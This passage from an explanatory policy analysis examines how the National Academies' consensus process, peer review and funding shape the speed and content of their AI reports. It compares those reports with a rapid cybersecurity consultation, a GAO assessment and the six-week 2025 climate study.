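The government's own review has no public outcome either. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced that it had suspended or debarred the National Academies. David Robbins of the law firm Jenner & Block said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (late September 2026) that the process "gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion." Federal work has continued in the meantime. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*, which Congress ordered in January, had its public briefing on December 4.

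Debarment is supposed to protect the government from unreliable contractors, not to punish them. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science*, a commentary strongly critical of the president, lists the usual grounds, such as deliberate failure to perform a contract or unpaid taxes. The administration would probably have to rely on a catch-all for any cause serious enough to affect a contractor's "present responsibility." It would have to give its reasons and let the National Academies respond. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years, but the government can suspend a contractor for up to 18 months while the case is pending, which could do much of the harm before anything is proved.

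The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that excluded contractors are generally ineligible for new federal contracts. If the National Academies were excluded, an AI study already under contract might continue, but an agency with a new question about AI would have to take it to another organization. Separate orders under a broad agreement, like the Army contract that paid for the biosecurity study, would also be at risk.

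Estimates of how much the National Academies depend on government money range from nearly half of their revenue (Zhang) to about 85 percent of their funding (the House committee). The estimates probably include different kinds of income. Even by the lowest estimate, losing government money would make it hard for the Academies to keep the staff who run AI studies.

Private donors could pay for some of the work, but Section 15 does not cover studies funded only by foundations. If the Academies were debarred over alleged bias, any AI studies that continued would therefore lose the legal safeguards against bias.

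## Peer review, consensus and the time they take

After the National Academies appoint a committee, its members must agree on a text and then satisfy anonymous reviewers. The dates of recent reports suggest that these two steps cause only part of the delay, even though people who think the process is too slow for AI would naturally blame them.

### From the first meeting to a draft

The committee on AI and biosecurity held an early meeting in June 2024. According to an agenda from the National Academies (2024), officials from the National Security Council and the Defense Department explained in open session what they wanted from the study, and members had half an hour to discuss it with them. The members then spent half an hour in closed session on a first discussion of the report's outline. Their first in-person meeting was two months later, according to the National Academies' schedule.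 It makes sense to start with an outline, since a committee needs some idea of its chapters to know which experts to invite.

More open sessions followed. The October 1 agenda from the National Academies (2024) lists talks on how transmissible diseases work, AI tools for developing countermeasures, and high-performance computing. The report came out less than six months later, so the committee had to finish the draft, have it reviewed and revise it in that time.

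Members argue over the draft in private. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, every author must approve the draft before it goes to reviewers and again after the revisions, so a single member who won't agree can delay a report. The others can qualify the disputed sentence until everyone accepts it, or the member can write a dissent, which the National Academies print with the report. David Greene and Maryann Keller did this in a 2002 report on fuel economy standards, because they rejected their colleagues' conclusion that making cars lighter and smaller had caused additional deaths.

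A committee can also describe a disagreement without resolving it, as the future-of-work committee did over the timing of further advances in AI.

### What reviewers judge

The reviewers are outside experts who receive the whole draft and the statement of task. They judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft answers every part of the task without going beyond it, "not whether they concur with the findings." They also check that the authors admit uncertainty, consider other viewpoints and avoid advocacy.

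One criterion that is particularly useful for AI requires a committee to acknowledge when a conclusion rests mainly on value judgments or its members' collective opinion, and to give its reasons. The committee can therefore publish a judgment on a question such as how much to trust an AI system's safety tests, even if the evidence is inconclusive.

The committee receives the comments without the reviewers' names. It has to consider all of them and submit a revised draft with its responses. One or two volunteer monitors decide whether the responses are adequate. A monitor can ask for more changes or recommend the report for sign-off, but the National Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. The sponsor sees neither the draft nor the findings before sign-off. After sign-off, the committee can make only minor editorial corrections.

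Anonymity lets a junior AI researcher criticize a famous one without worrying about job prospects. The National Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report, but never their comments. If a reviewer from an AI company persuaded a committee to drop a paragraph on regulation, the public would have no way to find out.

Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, complained that the National Academies had turned down the scientist Inez Fung as a member of the committee for a 2025 climate report because of possible bias, then chose Fung as a reviewer. The choice is more defensible than it sounds, because a reviewer can only comment, while a member can withhold approval from the whole report. But the National Academies refused to hand over their records of the decision, so outsiders can't check whether that was the reasoning.

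### Advice on budgets, agencies and laws

The National Academies list recommendations about budgets, organisation and statutes among the things that may need an additional institutional review. A proposal that Congress create an agency to license AI developers would probably qualify on all three grounds, since it would need money, a new body and a law. The list also includes original data analysis, illustrative examples, titles and summaries.

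The extra check is reasonable because experts on machine learning may know little about how agencies work, and a request for a bigger budget can look like a favour to the sponsor. But lawmakers can act most easily on advice about agencies and their budgets. The published principles don't explain who carries out the additional review or what would make a recommendation fail it, so it is hard to know how often committees weaken such advice or avoid giving it.

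The check allows some advice about spending. *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused with Traditional Computational Methods*, the National Academies' news release about the foundation-models report, calls for the Energy Department to keep investing in software and infrastructure.

### Cautious or credible

This process could make a report too cautious. Every committee member has to accept every conclusion, and then reviewers look for claims that go further than the evidence. A warning about AI systems that don't exist yet is at a disadvantage, because the best evidence for it would be available only once they exist.

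Judith Curry co-wrote a 2025 Energy Department report that questioned mainstream climate assessments. She argued that policymakers need to know when experts disagree about what the evidence shows, and that "'consensus' enforcement" had hidden these disagreements from them (Zhang, 2025, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*).

The foundation-models report may be an example of the same tendency. Its committee told the Energy Department to give priority to combining AI models with traditional methods, while keeping its expertise in the latter. Enthusiasts and sceptics might well settle on that as a compromise, but it may also be good advice. Nobody outside the committee can tell without seeing the drafts.

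However, the National Academies' 2025 climate report reached a strong conclusion. The committee reviewed whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, and concluded that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute." According to Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, the 16 authors included a former Chevron fellow and a former consultant to oil and gas companies. One reviewer had led the federal ocean and atmosphere agency during President Trump's first term. A conclusion is harder to dismiss when people with such different backgrounds have examined it.

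The Energy Department's report had five authors, all handpicked by the energy secretary, and the department did not name the report's reviewers. A federal judge found that the department broke transparency law in producing it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the report when it proposed to stop treating greenhouse gases as a danger, but backed away from attacking the science in its final rule, according to *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* (Guillén, 2026). The National Academies' report may have contributed to that change, although more than 85 other scientists also helped write a detailed rebuttal.

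Consensus is therefore easy to reach when the evidence is strong, and much harder when it is thin and experts disagree, as they do about many of the most important questions in AI. A firm warning from one of these committees deserves a lot of weight. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, since the members may have been worried but unable to agree on how to word one.

### How long AI reports have taken

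The dates below start with the law, order or agency request that prompted each study and end with the publication of its report. The exact dates of the first meetings are hard to establish.

| Report | Request | First meeting | Release | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of work | January 2021 | Unclear | Late 2024 | Nearly four years |
| AI and biosecurity | October 2023 | By June 2024 | March 2025 | About 16 months |
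| Foundation models | 2024 | Unclear | December 2025 | One to two years |

The future-of-work report took about twice as long as the two years that Congress had reportedly allowed. Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) described it as new on December 20, 2024. The biosecurity study was much faster. Its committee held its second meeting in June 2024, and the National Academies first briefed Congress on the report nine months later, on March 13, 2025. Up to seven of the study's 16 months therefore went to contracts, recruitment and other preparations before the committee had done much work. The National Academies briefed Congress on the foundation-models report on December 15, 2025.

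AI can change a great deal in 16 months. In July 2025 the best AI system scored about 5 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. By September 2026 the top score on a revised version was 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). A committee that described AI's mathematical ability in its first draft could have been badly wrong by publication. The parts of a report about employers and laws would age more slowly, since these usually change less quickly than test scores.

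### Reports that can't be updated

The National Academies allow a committee to revise its unfinished report to reflect "rapidly evolving technologies." After publication they will not revise a report, "even if the context or the science has evolved," except for rare, minor corrections of fact soon after it comes out.

The rule has advantages. An agency can't press the National Academies to rewrite a report it dislikes, and anyone who cites a page knows that the wording will stay the same. Reviewers have also approved that wording, and a later update would lack their approval unless they reviewed it too.

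A report's text is fixed once it is published, which is a serious drawback when the subject is AI. The future-of-work committee forecast that AI was unlikely to outcompete people at nearly everything soon, and that forecast will stay online in its 2024 wording however capable AI becomes. The same committee called for tracking AI's progress and its effects on workers in near real time, which a fixed report can't do. The National Academies can return to a topic, but a new study needs its own task, money and committee.

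### The 2026 cybersecurity consultation

The National Academies' faster option is the rapid expert consultation, in which a few named experts give their own views. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a rapid expert consultation on how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders. A private source, the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund, paid for it. On the project's public page, the National Academies (2026) give "growing interest" in the subject as the reason for the work and don't mention an agency request.

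The National Academies do not appear to have published a start date for the consultation. Its authors discussed the subject with the institution's Forum on Cyber Resilience in spring 2026. On May 11, D'Amico (2026) wrote in *Securing AI Systems* that the consultation was due "in the coming months," and it came out on June 24. The work may have taken only a few months, but the authors could have started well before the spring meeting.

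The review was similar to that of a consensus study. The National Academies name five reviewers, who did not see the final draft and did not have to endorse the conclusions. Susan Curry, a co-chair of the committee that oversees all report reviews, supervised the process. The main time saving was probably that only three people had to agree on the text, compared with 16 for the climate report.

In exchange for that speed, the consultation had a weaker mandate, which excluded formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice. The summary on the National Academies' site still says that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term, and that organisations "will need to adopt stronger security practices." It also suggests that limits on access to the most advanced models and on exports of critical hardware might give defenders some time, though probably not for long.

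Most readers would call that policy advice. The restriction seems to have affected the document's formal standing more than its content. An official could use the analysis but couldn't claim that the National Academies had recommended export controls.

### How the Government Accountability Office handled the same subject

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress, published its own assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, on November 20, 2026, five months after the consultation. The report is addressed to recipients in Congress, though it isn't clear which of them, if any, requested it.

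The duration of GAO's assessment is also uncertain. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in a database run by a network of parliamentary technology offices, lists a start date of May 2026, which would make the assessment a six-month project. That date may be wrong, because GAO's job number for the project is lower than those of some reports it issued in 2025. If GAO assigns these numbers in order, the work probably took more than a year.

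The two institutions also divided the work differently. At GAO, staff were responsible for the report and consulted outsiders through interviews and a multiday meeting with experts. At the National Academies, the three outside experts were the authors, and staff helped with research, editing and writing.

GAO didn't make recommendations either, but it could offer policy options, and it listed 16, with opportunities and considerations for each. The options include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions by AI security tools, and restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. A congressional aide drafting a bill would find this list more useful than the consultation's general discussion, but only the consultation was available to someone who needed a quick briefing in July.

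GAO and the National Academies agree on the important point that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate how good AI systems are at cyberattack or defence. GAO did not fill that gap even with more time and a larger staff, so the National Academies may not have lost much here by working quickly.

### A consensus study in six weeks

The 2025 climate report shows that even a full consensus study can be quick. On July 29, 2025, the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. According to *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025), the National Academy of Sciences announced on August 7 that it would review the evidence since 2009 and pay for the study itself. The National Academies (2025) released the report on September 17, five days before the EPA's deadline for public comments.

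In those 41 days the committee considered more than 200 public comments, and more than a dozen experts reviewed its report. The committee held closed meetings on August 20 and on August 25 and 26, so the drafting, review and revision that followed probably took about three weeks. Peer review alone can't explain why AI reports take more than a year.

House Republicans saw the speed as a sign of bias. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), Comer argued that the "unprecedented short timeline" for reviewing 16 years of evidence suggested a predetermined result. The House Science Committee (2026) later objected to the "markedly compressed timeline" and said the report came out less than a month after the study committee was formed, although the announcement and the release were almost six weeks apart.

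As further evidence, Comer's letter of August 2026 quoted the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" and wrongly attributed it to the press release that launched the study. Lowry's launch release doesn't contain the phrase, and Comer's own footnote cites the release from September 17, when the report was finished.

The emails Comer obtained are better evidence. A week before the launch, Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, asked the donor Carol Cicerone about using an endowment for the study. McNutt called the Energy Department's report "very biased" and the work of "a handful of climate deniers." Cicerone supported a report to the EPA on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction," as if the study's conclusion were already known.

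These emails show that the people who started and funded the study expected a particular result, but not that the committee ignored contrary evidence. The deadline is enough to explain the hurry. McNutt told Harvey and Waldman that the charge of a biased process was "a little ludicrous" given how the Energy Department had chosen its authors. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't address the emails, which became public later. The National Academies have withheld the minutes of the closed August meetings, which might have helped settle the matter.

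### Could an AI study be as fast?

The Academy saved time on the climate study by paying for it from its own endowments, so it had no sponsor to negotiate with. It could do the same for AI, or find a donor like the one who funded the cybersecurity consultation. But the safeguards in Section 15 would not cover such a study. After the past year's attacks, the institution's leaders might also hesitate to offer advice the government hadn't requested.

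A deadline also helped, because it forced everyone to stop. AI policy can have such deadlines too, for example when an agency invites comments on a proposed rule. The task was also narrow, because the committee only had to compare current evidence with the 2009 finding and draw conclusions, not design a new climate policy. An AI committee could work under similar limits, and it would then avoid the additional review required for advice on budgets and laws.

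The hardest condition to meet is having enough existing evidence. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) notes that scientists had studied human-caused warming for well over a century. The EPA's 2009 technical document also gave the committee a starting point. Few AI questions have comparable groundwork. Six weeks would not be enough to settle whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because there is no agreed way to measure it. How quickly AI will replace workers would be even harder to settle.

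The best candidates are updates to the National Academies' own reports. A committee could take the 2025 report on AI and biosecurity and ask which of its conclusions still hold for current AI models. It would have a clear baseline, a limited number of new experiments to review and probably help from several members of the earlier committee. The rule against revising the old report would not prevent this, because the update would be a new study.
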